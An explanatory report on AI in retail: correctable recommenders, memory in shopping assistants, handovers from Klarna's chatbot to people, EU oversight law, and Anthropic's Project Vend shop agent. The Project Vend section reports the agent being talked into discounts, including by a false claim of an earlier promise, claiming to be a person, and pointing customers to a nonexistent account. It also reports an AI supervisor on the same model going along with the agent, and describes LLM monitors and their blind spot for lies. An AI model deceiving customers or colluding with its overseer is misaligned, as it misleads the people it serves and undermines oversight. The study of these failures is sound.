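Recent research separates temporary requests from lasting changes to a customer's recommendations. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) describes a system that lets people make requests in ordinary language that affect only their current recommendations. Ana could ask for no toys today and still see them when she returns to shop for her nephew's birthday. Having a large language model judge every product for every request would be slow, so a smaller model is trained to imitate its judgments about whether someone making a given request would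 like a given item.

*Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) instead gives each person a written profile to read and edit. Ana could delete an outdated statement, or temporarily emphasise a style that differs from her usual purchases. The profile can work alongside a shop's existing recommender. Because it would reveal much more to another reader than a list of meaningless numbers, the paper recommends treating it as personal data.

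Editing a profile doesn't necessarily change the recommendations. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) set out to check earlier work claiming that written profiles can predict people's ratings at least as well as their full review histories do. But a model could predict ratings well from a profile and still respond badly when someone changes a sentence in it. *SteerEval* (2026) offers a way to test such edits and notes that earlier research had largely assumed they would work.

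A customer's edits may fail because the shop combines the profile with other data. Suppose a shop bases 30 percent of each score on Ana's written profile and 70 percent on her record. She deletes "buys toys" from the profile, so the volcano's profile score falls to zero, but its score from her record is still 1.8. Its total is 0.7 × 1.8 = 1.26. The coffee filters score 0.8 on both, so their total is 0.8 and the volcano still ranks above them. Her edit would put the filters first only if the profile's weight were more than about 56 percent. *CLEAR* (2026) tries to avoid this kind of problem by giving each written interest a single identity throughout the system, so that an edit also affects which items the system selects and how much exposure they get.

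A shop could test an edit by changing one sentence in copies of many customer profiles and comparing the recommendations before and after. Deleting "buys toys" should remove most of the toys but keep the coffee equipment. If the coffee equipment disappears too, customers will have good reason to fear editing their profiles.

### Assistants that remember the customer

Shopping assistants make it easier for customers to express corrections, but they also give them more to correct. In November 2025, Amazon announced that its assistant Rufus could remember details about customers, according to PPC Land (2025). In Amazon's example, a customer has mentioned that her two sons, aged five and eight, are sporty. When she later asks for presents for them, Rufus can suggest books about famous athletes without asking their ages or interests.

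Amazon replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping in the United States in May 2026. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reports that more than 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025, by Amazon's count. The new assistant remembers conversations across Amazon's website, app and Echo speakers for whichever profile is logged in, according to Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping*. A mistake on one device can therefore carry over to the others. If Ana's flatmate asked about baby food while Ana's profile was logged in, the assistant might attribute the question to Ana.

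Chain Store Age reported that customers could ask Rufus what shopping information it remembered about them. They can also view and update details such as family members, pets and dietary needs, according to Blockport's *Amazon folds Rufus into Alexa for Shopping*. Amazon also introduced a "Tell us about you" feature, which PPC Land describes as using what customers say about themselves, not only their browsing. Such statements are easier to check than inferences, but they also go out of date.

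An assistant needs to let customers both delete a detail and record that it is false, because it may infer a deleted detail again. For example, a customer whose golden retriever has died might delete the dog from the assistant's memory, but her record would still contain three years of dog food purchases. Unless the assistant also stores that she no longer has a dog, it may infer one from those purchases and offer her a new lead.

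The published figures don't show whether these memories are accurate. Amazon said customers who used Rufus while shopping were 60 percent more likely to buy something during that session. But people who ask a shop assistant questions are often close to buying anyway, and a customer can buy a product even if her profile contains a mistake.

### How people correct a machine that keeps making mistakes

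A laundry-sorting experiment gives some idea of how people behave when they correct a machine repeatedly. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task*, Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues (2025) asked 42 people to teach a "trainee robot" called "Laundrobot" to put 12 items of clothing into four baskets. The robot was a human actor in mirrored sunglasses, but the researchers hadn't told participants that an actor would play it.

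For 16 participants, Laundrobot made no deliberate errors. For the other 26, it made mistakes on six of the items, usually by dropping them in the wrong basket. Half of these participants had to retrieve the item and repeat the instruction, while Laundrobot helped the other half correct the mistake.

Many participants treated Laundrobot's mistakes as a chance to teach it. They spoke louder, repeated themselves, gave more precise directions or explained what had gone wrong, and some stopped it before it dropped an item in the wrong basket. One participant gave up and picked up the item. Others blamed their own instructions. Participants said "sorry" 31 times over items with an error and 15 times over the rest, though they also talked more when something went wrong. They may also have felt more need to apologise because they could see a person in front of them.

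Reactions usually weakened as the errors continued. One participant laughed, smiled and bent towards Laundrobot after the first error, but only smiled and said "ok" after the fourth. Barnard and colleagues suggest this may reflect acceptance or resignation.

If online customers behave similarly, a fall in corrections doesn't prove that a shop's recommendations have improved. Customers may have stopped expecting anything better, or may blame themselves for clicking on the wrong things. The comparison has limits, because Laundrobot's errors were obvious and participants had to finish the task, whereas a shopper can ignore a bad suggestion.

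### Profiles that confirm themselves

In *Responsible Personalisation*, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) discuss what can go wrong when robots adapt to individuals. They draw on published research and workshop debates among 16 experts from robotics, law, psychology and other fields. They don't oppose personalisation, and cite evidence of its benefits, such as a study in which students learned more from a personalised robot tutor in the room than from voice-only or on-screen versions.

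Andriella and colleagues distinguish personalisation, in which the system infers what a person is like, from customisation, in which the person chooses the settings. Customisation is more transparent but takes effort, and it favours people with the time, confidence and technical skill to do it. Letting people guide how the machine adapts can protect their autonomy and reduce bias. It can also slow the system down, and people's feedback may be contradictory or change over time. They consider it an open question whether people stay engaged enough to keep giving feedback.

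One risk they describe is that a user model becomes harder to correct as the system collects more evidence that seems to confirm it. Recommendations can cause this even when a customer's clicks reflect her real preferences. Suppose a shop shows Ana nine toys and one coffee product on each page, and she clicks on 5 percent of the toys and 10 percent of the coffee products she sees. She then clicks on an average of 0.45 toys and 0.10 coffee products per page, so toys receive 82 percent of her clicks even though she is twice as likely to click on a coffee product when she sees one. If the system counts only clicks, they will seem to confirm that it was right to show her toys. The shop could correct this by dividing her clicks on each kind of product by the number of times she saw that kind, as long as it still shows her some coffee products.

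The system's own measures can hide the problem. As its predictions narrow, they may become more accurate because the customer has fewer chances to contradict them. Andriella and colleagues therefore call for outside audits of fairness and of the range of behaviour a model still allows.

They also warn of lost autonomy, manipulation, invasions of privacy and dehumanisation, by which they mean treating a person as no more than a profile to optimise. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence so far that robots dehumanise people. Some of the other risks may be greater with a robot than on a website, since a robot can seem caring or authoritative and can observe people in their homes. But a shopping assistant that remembers a customer's children and diet raises similar privacy questions, and a shop has a motive to influence what that customer buys.

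### Should customers supervise the recommender?

Customers are the most likely to be right about their own wishes. Only Ana knows whether she bought the dinosaur for herself, so a professional who overrides the software has to guess. Letting her decide also protects her from a machine that overrides her requests based on its estimate of her needs. She may still be wrong about what she will enjoy, or change her mind, so the machine should follow her corrections but make them reversible.

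If Ana needs three minutes to find the right page and exclude the dinosaur, and ignoring the unwanted toy suggestions takes her two seconds on each of 40 visits a year, she would spend 180 seconds to save 80, so it makes sense to ignore them. Ticking a "this is a gift" box at checkout takes two seconds and would be worth her while. The shop also gains better suggestions and cleaner training data from the correction, so it has good reason to make correcting this easy.

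Customers also can't see enough to supervise the whole system. Ana can object only to products that the recommender shows her. She can't tell whether the shop ranked the volcano highly because of her record or because it earns a large margin. Controls don't necessarily remove such doubts. In four focus groups with 21 Dutch news readers, Harambam, Bountouridis and colleagues (2019) found that participants sometimes distrusted the controls on a news recommender.

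A shop shouldn't treat silence as approval. If 1,000 customers have a wrong entry in their profiles and 8 percent correct it, the shop could mistake the remaining 920 wrong entries for confirmed ones. It would learn more by asking a random sample of customers with the entry one easy question, such as whether they still buy things for a small child. If 200 people answer and 40 say no, the entry is probably wrong for 15 to 26 percent of the customers who have it, if those who answered are typical.

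## Klarna's assistant: handing a customer over to a person

Suppose Ana bought running shoes online through Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later. She returned the shoes, but Klarna keeps reminding her to pay. Unlike a bad recommendation, a bill isn't safe to ignore, so she opens a chat, and an AI assistant answers. If the assistant can't settle the matter, she needs a handover to a person who can. The figures Klarna advertised when it launched the assistant covered how much work the software did, but not how often it passed customers to a person or how long they then waited.

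### From "700 agents" to "always a human"

Klarna announced the assistant's first results in February 2024. OpenAI's models power the assistant, and its customer story *Klarna* reports 2.3 million conversations in the first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Customers finished their errands in under 2 minutes instead of 11, repeat inquiries fell by 25 percent, and satisfaction was on a par with human agents. Klarna also claimed that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and would improve its profit by $40 million that year. All of these figures are self-reported, without the calculations behind them.

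The figure of 700 is odd because each person would have had to handle about 3,300 chats to get through 2.3 million in a month. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied service agents at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, who handled about 430 chats each in four weeks. Some of them may have worked part-time, but that is unlikely to explain a nearly eightfold gap. Either most of the assistant's chats needed much less work than usual, or Klarna counted only some of them when it calculated the 700. If the assistant got the easy questions and people got the hard ones, equal satisfaction scores wouldn't show that it answered the same question as well as a person.

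When Klarna launched its assistant, Direct Selling News reported that customers could still choose a live agent. But Fortune (2024) reported that the company had stopped most hiring outside engineering.

According to Fortune (2025), Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He also wanted customers to know that "there will be always a human if you want" (PYMNTS, *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*).

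The change was smaller than the return to human service that many outlets described. Klarna still had several thousand human agents at the time, as heise online's *After AI offensive* points out, and they worked for outside contractors. Siemiatkowski was testing what he called an "Uber-type of setup", in which people log in from home, and he hoped it would eventually replace the contractors' agents. A spokesperson told Fortune that Klarna still wasn't replacing employees who left, and was hiring only freelance service agents. IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reported in July 2026 that Klarna had resumed recruiting people for complex cases.

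The assistant kept growing. In November 2025 Klarna said, again citing its own figures, that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). On the same earnings call, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna interviewed more than 200 customers a week to learn from its service contacts (Klarna, *Earnings Call Transcript*). These interviews could reveal problems that the chat statistics miss, if they include customers who gave up.

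In February 2026 Klarna reported that its headcount had fallen by 49 percent since the end of 2022. Siemiatkowski expects it to fall from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. He said that jobs built on "human connection" would remain, but his examples were employees who look after large retailers, not those who answer shoppers. A company's headcount doesn't normally include its contractors' staff, so these figures are a poor guide to how many people are available to someone like Ana.

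Klarna's press release *From returns to restaurant bookings* (17 November 2026) announces a personal assistant for WhatsApp and iMessage that handles returns and bookings and drafts emails for the customer to approve. The assistant, Klarna's newest product, is separate from its service chatbot, and only a small group of customers can use it so far.

### Why a closed chat may not be a solved problem

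Service managers often use the term "containment rate" for the share of chats that end without a human agent joining. The rate rises when the software solves more problems, but also when customers can't find out how to reach a person. The table compares two invented firms with the same chatbot, which can solve the problem in 630 of every 1,000 chats. At both firms, human agents solve 80 percent of the problems that reach them.

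| | Option to reach a person is hard to find | Option is easy to find |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Passed to a person | 100 | 300 |
| Closed without a person | 900 (90%) | 700 (70%) |
| Solved by the chatbot | 630 | 630 |
| Solved by a person | 80 | 240 |
| Solved in total | 710 (71%) | 870 (87%) |

The first firm has a higher containment rate but provides worse service. It pays for a third as many human conversations, so its accounts will look better until the unhappy customers leave.

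Counting chats instead of problems also distorts the containment rate. If Ana gives up on the chatbot on Monday and Tuesday and reaches a person on Wednesday, the firm records three chats, two of them closed without a person. Its containment rate for Ana is 67 percent, although the chatbot never solved her problem. Like Presto's "non-intervention" rate, the containment rate depends on what the firm counts.

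Repeat inquiries are a better measure, but a fall in them can also mislead. Ana stops writing if Klarna cancels the bill or if she decides that paying for the shoes is less trouble than another chat. Klarna's 25 percent drop is good news only if few customers gave up. Human agents don't always solve the problem either. At Alibaba, 38 percent of customers who had chatted with a person came back about the same issue within three days.

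Satisfaction scores leave out most customers. Only about 15 percent of the Alibaba chats received a rating, and people who abandon a chat may be especially unlikely to give one. A firm would learn more by following each problem until it ends. In Ana's case, it could check whether the warehouse received the shoes, whether the bill disappeared and whether she paid it anyway. It could also phone a random sample of customers whose chats the software marked as closed.

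### When to hand a customer over

The simplest trigger for a handover is the customer's request for a person, though firms often have the assistant ask what the problem is first. One question is useful because it helps to find the right department. But if the assistant answers every request for a person with another suggestion, the customers who most need help will have to argue for it.

A firm can also hand a customer over when the software's confidence is low, using a threshold like the one for Just Walk Out receipts. But a chatbot can fail to help Ana for different reasons. It may fail to interpret her message, lack information about Klarna's rule on returns, or have that information but no power to cancel a bill. In the last case, it could give a correct answer with very high confidence while Ana still owes money for shoes she doesn't have. The rule for handing over should therefore also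 cover requests that the software has no authority to grant.

A payments company may want a person to handle some subjects however confident the software is, probably including fraud, a death in the family and serious debt. A keyword list will miss a customer who writes "my husband used to deal with this" without mentioning that he has died. It will also hand over a customer who is only asking how to avoid fraud in general. Missing a case can do real harm, so the firm should accept many needless handovers.

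Repeated failure is the trigger that firms can most easily calculate. Let *p* be the chance that one more attempt by the software works, *t* the minutes it takes, and *w* the minutes it would take to get help from a person, including the queue. Going straight to a person takes *w* minutes. Trying the software once more takes

t + (1 − p) × w

minutes on average, since the customer still needs a person if the attempt fails. Another attempt saves time when

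p × w > t

If the software takes 2 minutes per attempt and a person takes 11 minutes, another attempt is worth making only if it has at least an 18 percent chance of success. The chance might be that high after one failure. After two, the software has already offered its best answers, so the chance is probably lower and the firm should hand the customer over to a person.

The same calculation shows how a firm can make its chatbot look better by letting its human service get worse. If a shortage of agents raises *w* from 11 to 40 minutes, another attempt with the chatbot is worth Ana's time even at a 5 percent chance of success. Customers will then keep using the chatbot, and the containment rate will rise.

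### What the person receives, and what happens when nobody is free

Customers don't want to repeat their explanations when a person takes over from a chatbot. At Alibaba, the chatbot retrieves the order history and suggests solutions from a fixed set. If that fails, a human agent can take over in the same chat window. A panel beside the chat shows the agent the customer's contact details, orders and earlier conversations, and the agent can search a library of standard replies and procedures. An algorithm chooses the agent, based partly on past performance.

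For Ana's bill, the agent would need the order, the parcel's tracking number, proof that the software has confirmed her identity, and a record of what the software has already tried and promised. If it told Ana that the reminders would stop by Friday, the agent has to keep that promise or explain why not.

A language model can condense all this into a few lines, which saves reading time but can pass the software's mistakes on to the agent. Suppose the assistant misread Ana's first message, and the summary reads "customer disputes late fee". An agent who relies on it will explain the fee, and Ana will have to correct the agent as well as the assistant. The agent is unlikely to catch the mistake without seeing the conversation. A safer design puts Ana's own words next to the summary and has the agent confirm the problem with her in one sentence.

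Even a well-prepared handover fails if nobody answers. Suppose 20 agents each finish five chats an hour, or 100 in total. On the Monday after a big sale, the software passes on 120 customers an hour. The queue grows by 20 an hour, so after three hours 60 people are waiting and the next customer will wait 36 minutes. Klarna's plan to use people who log in from home could help with such peaks if enough of them are willing to work at those times.

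When the wait is long, the software can give an honest estimate of it and offer a call at a fixed time, or take a message that an agent answers later. It should keep the case open until a person has handled it, and stop anything that hurts the customer while she waits. For Ana, that means suspending the payment reminders and any late fees, which costs Klarna little and removes most of the urgency.

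### Support workers who could ignore the AI

After a handover, AI can keep helping the person who took over. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied a tool that suggested replies to support agents at a large American software firm. Their data cover 5,172 agents. Most worked in the Philippines, and many never had the tool. The agents answered technical questions from small businesses in chats that lasted about 40 minutes. Only the agents could see the suggestions, and they could send, edit or ignore them. The tool made no suggestion when it had too little training data for the situation.

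The firm gave the tool to 1,636 of these agents at different times. Managers chose who received it, and the chosen agents were already solving 2.0 problems an hour. With the tool they solved 2.5, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. Because the chosen agents already solved more problems, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's results with the change over the same period among agents without the tool, and adjusted for growing experience. They estimated that the tool added 0.30 solved problems an hour to an average of 1.97, a gain of 15 percent. A small randomised pilot at the firm gave similar results for the 22 agents who received the tool.

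Most of the gain came from speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems solved rose by only 1.3 percentage points, which could be chance, and customer satisfaction hardly changed. Customers did become more polite, and they asked agents less often to hand them over to a manager.

New and less skilled agents benefited most. Agents with less than a month's experience solved about 0.7 more problems an hour, while those with more than a year saw no gain. Agents with the tool did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 percent. The most skilled fifth solved no more problems per hour, and their resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly.

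The tool's training explains much of this pattern. Its developers trained it on past conversations, labelled by outcome and by whether one of the firm's best agents had handled them. Beginners could therefore learn the best agents' methods from it, but the best agents had little to learn and may have found it easier to accept an adequate suggestion than to write a better reply. If they copy its suggestions, the tool could eventually get worse, because their conversations will contain fewer new answers to train it on.

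On average, agents followed 38 percent of the suggestions. Those who followed the fewest in their first month still became about 10 percent more productive, and those who followed the most gained close to 25 percent. This doesn't prove that everyone should follow more, because the agents who followed the most may have been those for whom the suggestions were most useful. During outages, when the tool made no suggestions, agents still worked faster than before they had the tool, which is better evidence that they learned something.

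Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the final version of their study in The Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025, but the firm introduced the tool mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter, nearly two years before ChatGPT. The tool used an early GPT model.

The Alibaba trial tested a newer system, built on the company's Qwen language models, in January and February 2024. The trial included 5,940 agents with less than a year's experience, and Alibaba gave 2,895 of them, chosen at random, access to the assistant. At the start of a chat, the assistant suggested what the problem was and how to solve it. Agents could send a suggestion with one click, edit it first or ignore it.

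Access to the assistant shortened the time needed to identify the problem by 8.2 percent and the whole chat by 1.1 percent, or about six seconds. Average ratings rose by 0.04 points on a five-point scale. These effects are small partly because many agents rarely used the assistant. Ni and colleagues estimate that, for agents who took it up because they had access, using it in every chat would have about four times the effect.

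The assistant did not reduce repeat contacts. Ni and colleagues point out that Alibaba's rules on what agents could offer stayed the same, so the agents explained the available solutions sooner and perhaps better, but had no new ones. This matters for any handover, because a person with no more power than the chatbot to cancel Ana's bill may make the conversation more pleasant but leave her owing the money.

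Differences between agents were much larger than the average effect. Access raised ratings by 0.81 points for the fifth of agents with the lowest ratings before the trial, but lowered them by 0.28 points for the top fifth and increased that group's repeat contacts by 0.9 percentage points. Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and the best ones seem to have left customers waiting longer while they worked in other chats. The evidence is suggestive, since Alibaba didn't randomise when agents switched. Automation bias is unlikely to explain the top fifth's results, because they used the suggestions in only 18 percent of their chats, against 39 percent for the bottom fifth.

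In both studies, the best workers did slightly or clearly worse on quality with the tool. A firm that sends its hardest handovers to its best agents should test the tool separately on those agents. Neither study tested when a chatbot should hand a customer over to a person. Even Alibaba's system is old by 2026 standards.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that software alone makes and that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. A company may still automate such decisions if a contract requires it, a law allows it or the person explicitly agrees. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

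Most retail personalisation falls outside Article 22 because its effects are too small. Recommending a toy volcano to Ana doesn't change her legal position or affect her in a similarly serious way. European data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines that targeted advertising usually falls outside the rule too, but that personalised prices could fall within it if they were high enough to keep someone from buying. The regulation itself gives automatic refusal of credit as an example of a decision it covers, while a chatbot's answer about opening hours is clearly not covered. The rule therefore matters much more for Klarna's lending decisions than for its customer service chats.

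Under the guidelines, the person must also have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data instead of routinely applying the software's result. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the decision if the lender relies on it heavily, so a lender can't avoid the rule by having a clerk copy the score into a letter.

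It is uncertain whether this right leads to better decisions. It helps only people who know that software made the decision and who object to it, so a company can comply while leaving most of its errors uncorrected. Human reviewers can also miss many errors, as they did in Michigan's unemployment system. Companies should therefore measure how well their reviewers do, although Article 22 doesn't require it.

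Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

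The duty applies only to high-risk systems, which include those for listed uses, such as hiring and assessing creditworthiness, and safety components of certain products. Customer service chatbots, recommenders and coffee kiosks aren't on the list, so Article 14 doesn't entitle Ana to talk to a person about her shoes. The Act separately requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious.

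The duties for high-risk systems also don't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. So there is no evidence on how well Article 14 works, only mixed results from research on human oversight in general.

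Financial firms face stricter rules. Since June 2026, an EU directive on financial contracts made at a distance has given consumers the right to ask for a person when a firm explains its product through a chatbot or similar online tool. They can do so before they sign and, in justified cases, afterwards. The person's job is to explain the product, which doesn't require the power to change the terms.

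The EU's new consumer credit directive, which national laws must apply from 20 November 2026, extends to most pay-later services like Klarna's. If a lender uses automated processing to assess whether a customer can repay, she can ask a person for an explanation, give her own view and request a review of the assessment and the decision. Unlike the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, this one applies even when software didn't decide alone, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee nominally sign off. The right is too new for there to be evidence on how many refusals the reviews will overturn.

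Spain has gone furthest towards a general right to reach a person. Its customer service law of December 2025 applies to large companies and to suppliers of basic services such as energy, water and telecoms. These companies may not rely on automated systems alone, and customers can ask for a person. Companies must on average answer 95 percent of these requests within three minutes when they are made by telephone. They have until late December 2026 to adapt, so nobody can yet compare service before and after the change.

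The three-minute limit addresses the queue, the part of a handover that a company can most easily neglect to save money. But a company can meet the limit with polite agents who have no power to cancel a bill, as the unchanged repeat contacts at Alibaba suggest. Spain's authorities could check for this by asking companies to report both how quickly a person answered and how many customers returned with the same problem after speaking to one.

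## Project Vend: human approval for an AI shopkeeper

In March 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, put an AI agent in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. The agent could set prices, grant discounts and promise customers almost anything, but people had to place its orders and stock the shelves. The shop lost money at first and later made a profit. Anthropic and its partner have published many of the mistakes, including some that an approval gate stopped and some that no gate covered.

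### A shop that takes requests

Anthropic ran the experiment, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety. The shop had a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The experiment's first phase lasted from 13 March to 17 April, according to Vedomosti's *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026). Anthropic nicknamed the agent Claudius. It ran on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 and could search the web, keep notes, change prices and chat with customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

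Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund recalled in Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, that he and his co-founder, Lukas Petersson, had expected the agent to study sales and choose snacks. Instead, employees used Slack to ask for whatever they liked. One jokingly requested a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal, and others wanted cubes too. When somebody asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, the agent quickly found two suppliers of Dutch goods. Another employee suggested taking pre-orders, and the agent announced a "Custom Concierge" service. The founders explained in The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, a 2025 interview, that Andon Labs later gave the agent a memory of the people it chatted with.

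This kind of personalisation takes little guesswork because customers ask for the items they want, such as a tungsten cube. The agent also personalised prices by giving discounts to people who argued for them. One employee got $200 from the agent by claiming that it had already promised a discount, according to CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*. A person checking such a claim would need a record of the earlier conversation.

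### What the agent could do alone

The table shows who had to act in these shops during 2025.

| Act | Did a person have to act? |
|---|---|
| Buying stock | Yes, a person placed and paid for the order |
| Sending email to outsiders | Yes, a person read it first (in the first phase, the email tool couldn't reach outsiders at all) |
| Paying a refund | Yes, Andon Labs' staff did this by hand |
| Restocking and delivery | Yes, for physical reasons |
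| Setting a price | No |
| Giving a discount or a free item | No |
| Selling store credit | No |
| Promising a product or a delivery date | No |

People were sometimes involved without making the decisions. Staff restocked the fridge on the agent's instructions. People also handled refunds, but the agents could decide who got one. Humans could refuse purchases but seldom did. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that Andon Labs was "very, like, lenient" and would step in over something like a $6,000 titanium cube.

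That leniency made sense in an experiment meant to expose the agent's mistakes, but it was expensive. The shop's value fell most steeply when the agent bought a lot of metal cubes and offered them below cost. Human intermediaries had placed its orders. An approval gate is much more useful when the request includes what the agent has already promised. If an order is for ten cubes at $80 each, a person who sees only the supplier, the quantity and the $800 total has no reason to object. If the request also shows that the agent has quoted customers $60 a cube, the $200 loss is obvious.

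The agent was also told in its instructions that Andon Labs charged an hourly fee for physical work but answered questions for free (Anthropic). It still quoted prices for the cubes without doing any research.

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius. The agent ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to an employee fridge that had it for free. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25 percent discount for Anthropic employees, it announced an end to discount codes, then offered them again within days. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also claimed to be a person for a night and a morning, and offered to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

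### Better tools and required procedures

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the company switched to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent could now always see what its stock had cost. It also had software for tracking customers and orders, and a browser for comparing suppliers. It could send a payment link before ordering, so customers had to pay for unusual requests in advance. Anthropic deliberately gave it no way to pay suppliers, so that it always had to ask a person before buying.

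The agents also became more specialised. Andon Labs ran separate branches of Claudius for different Slack conversations, because a single agent had struggled to switch between ten requests at once. A second agent, Clothius, designed T-shirts, hats and other custom goods. The business expanded to New York and London.

According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow procedures. In the first phase, it tended to answer a request with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Its new instructions required it to research both before replying. Prices and delivery estimates went up, but both became more realistic.

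The shops made a profit every week from October 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Stress balls earned a margin above 40 percent, while the shop's branded hats sold at a 50 percent loss. Changes to the models, tools and procedures overlapped, and employees grew tired of pressing for discounts. Anthropic's view that the procedures helped a great deal is therefore an informed judgment that no experiment has tested. The company acknowledges that the agents still needed a lot of human support, but doesn't say how much that work cost.

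### The AI manager

Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI "CEO" called Seymour Cash, which set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and decided whether Claudius could treat a customer leniently. Anthropic hoped this would end the indiscriminate discounts and gifts.

Discounts fell by about 80 percent, and the number of free items halved. Seymour Cash turned down more than 100 requests for leniency but approved about eight times as many, or roughly 89 percent of the total. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. The table applies these changes to invented starting figures.

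| | Before the CEO | With the CEO |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts | 100 × $5 = $500 | 20 × $5 = $100 |
| Free items | 20 × $4 = $80 | 10 × $4 = $40 |
| Refunds | 10 × $20 = $200 | 30 × $20 = $600 |
| Store credits | 10 × $10 = $100 | 20 × $10 = $200 |
| Total given up | $880 | $940 |

A manager who looked only at discounts would see a great success, even if the shop was giving up more money than before. Anthropic doesn't publish the amounts, so the total given up may instead have fallen. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money in spite of its CEO.

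Anthropic's explanation is that Seymour Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and shared many of the same blind spots. Let *p* be the chance that Claudius supports a harmful request, and *s* the chance that the supervisor approves a harmful request that Claudius supports. The share of harmful requests that get through is

*p* × *s*

Suppose Claudius approves 20 percent of harmful requests (*p*). If a supervisor also approves 20 percent, but its mistakes are independent of Claudius's, 4 in 100 harmful requests get through. If the supervisor runs on the same model, whatever persuaded Claudius will probably persuade it too. If it approves 80 percent of the harmful requests that Claudius approved (*s*), 16 in 100 get through. A tired person who misses 40 percent would let through only 8 in 100, provided her mistakes are unrelated to Claudius's. She would be a better supervisor for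 Claudius than the same-model agent, even though she misses more harmful requests than either agent does alone. She loses that advantage if she reads only Claudius's argument for making an exception.

Some of the requests may have been reasonable, so the reported approval rate of 89 percent isn't an estimate of *s*. But the founders' account of how the agents talked supports Anthropic's explanation. Backlund told Latent Space that Seymour Cash began as a tough manager. Claudius would reply that a certain customer was in a difficult situation, Seymour Cash would allow an exception, and after enough messages the two would agree. Petersson hypothesises that both models were still helpful assistants underneath, and that hours of talking to each other brought this out. Some nights they exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

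Neither agent noticed that a proposed onion contract was illegal. An employee had proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour Cash drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, $260 in all, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price changed. Seymour Cash cancelled the plan after another employee told the agents that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Nobody had assigned this employee to check contracts, so the shop was lucky that somebody knew the law and spoke up.

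The model may have had the relevant knowledge. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that a model will usually recognise an illegal act if asked about it directly, but may not notice while someone is talking it into the act. A second model might therefore supervise better if it saw only the contract and answered one question, such as whether the deal was legal. It would have no conversation with Claudius that could gradually lead it to agree.

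This may also be why procedures worked better than the CEO, Seymour Cash. Looking up a supplier's price gives the agent outside information, so it would have to explain away a cost of $80 to charge $60. Asking Seymour Cash added only a second opinion from the same model.

### How Andon Labs watched seven machines

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven machines at AI companies and related firms, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. The machines ran on six language models. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) says people could still read almost every exchange between the agents and their customers, but couldn't keep up with the rest of the agents' output, including their reasoning, tool use and messages to each other.

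Other language models therefore checked the agents in real time for clear signs of misbehaviour. To save money, each check covered only a short window of messages. The windows overlapped so that an important exchange wouldn't be split between two of them. For example, if each window has 20 messages and shares five with the next, any six messages in a row appear together in at least one window.

These monitors can spot a threat or an obscene message, but they have trouble detecting lies. If an agent tells a customer that an order is on its way, the message looks harmless unless the monitor can also see that the agent never placed the order. Andon Labs therefore periodically exported the full histories and had a reasoning model search them in much larger pieces. This could reveal a false promise, but possibly only after the customer had waited a week.

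A person who reads the agent's output can help it without blocking its actions. Andon Labs found that agents often improved when somebody reminded them of their profit goal and asked whether a plan was feasible. Both staff and well-meaning customers could do this. But most machines had customers who tried to fool the agent several times a day, which gave Andon Labs free safety tests. The number of failures it found is therefore a poor guide to how an agent would behave in an ordinary office.

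### $50,000 of credit for $1,000

One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, launched a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. A customer, whom Andon Labs calls Mark, found nothing in stock that he wanted and asked to buy credit to use later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1.

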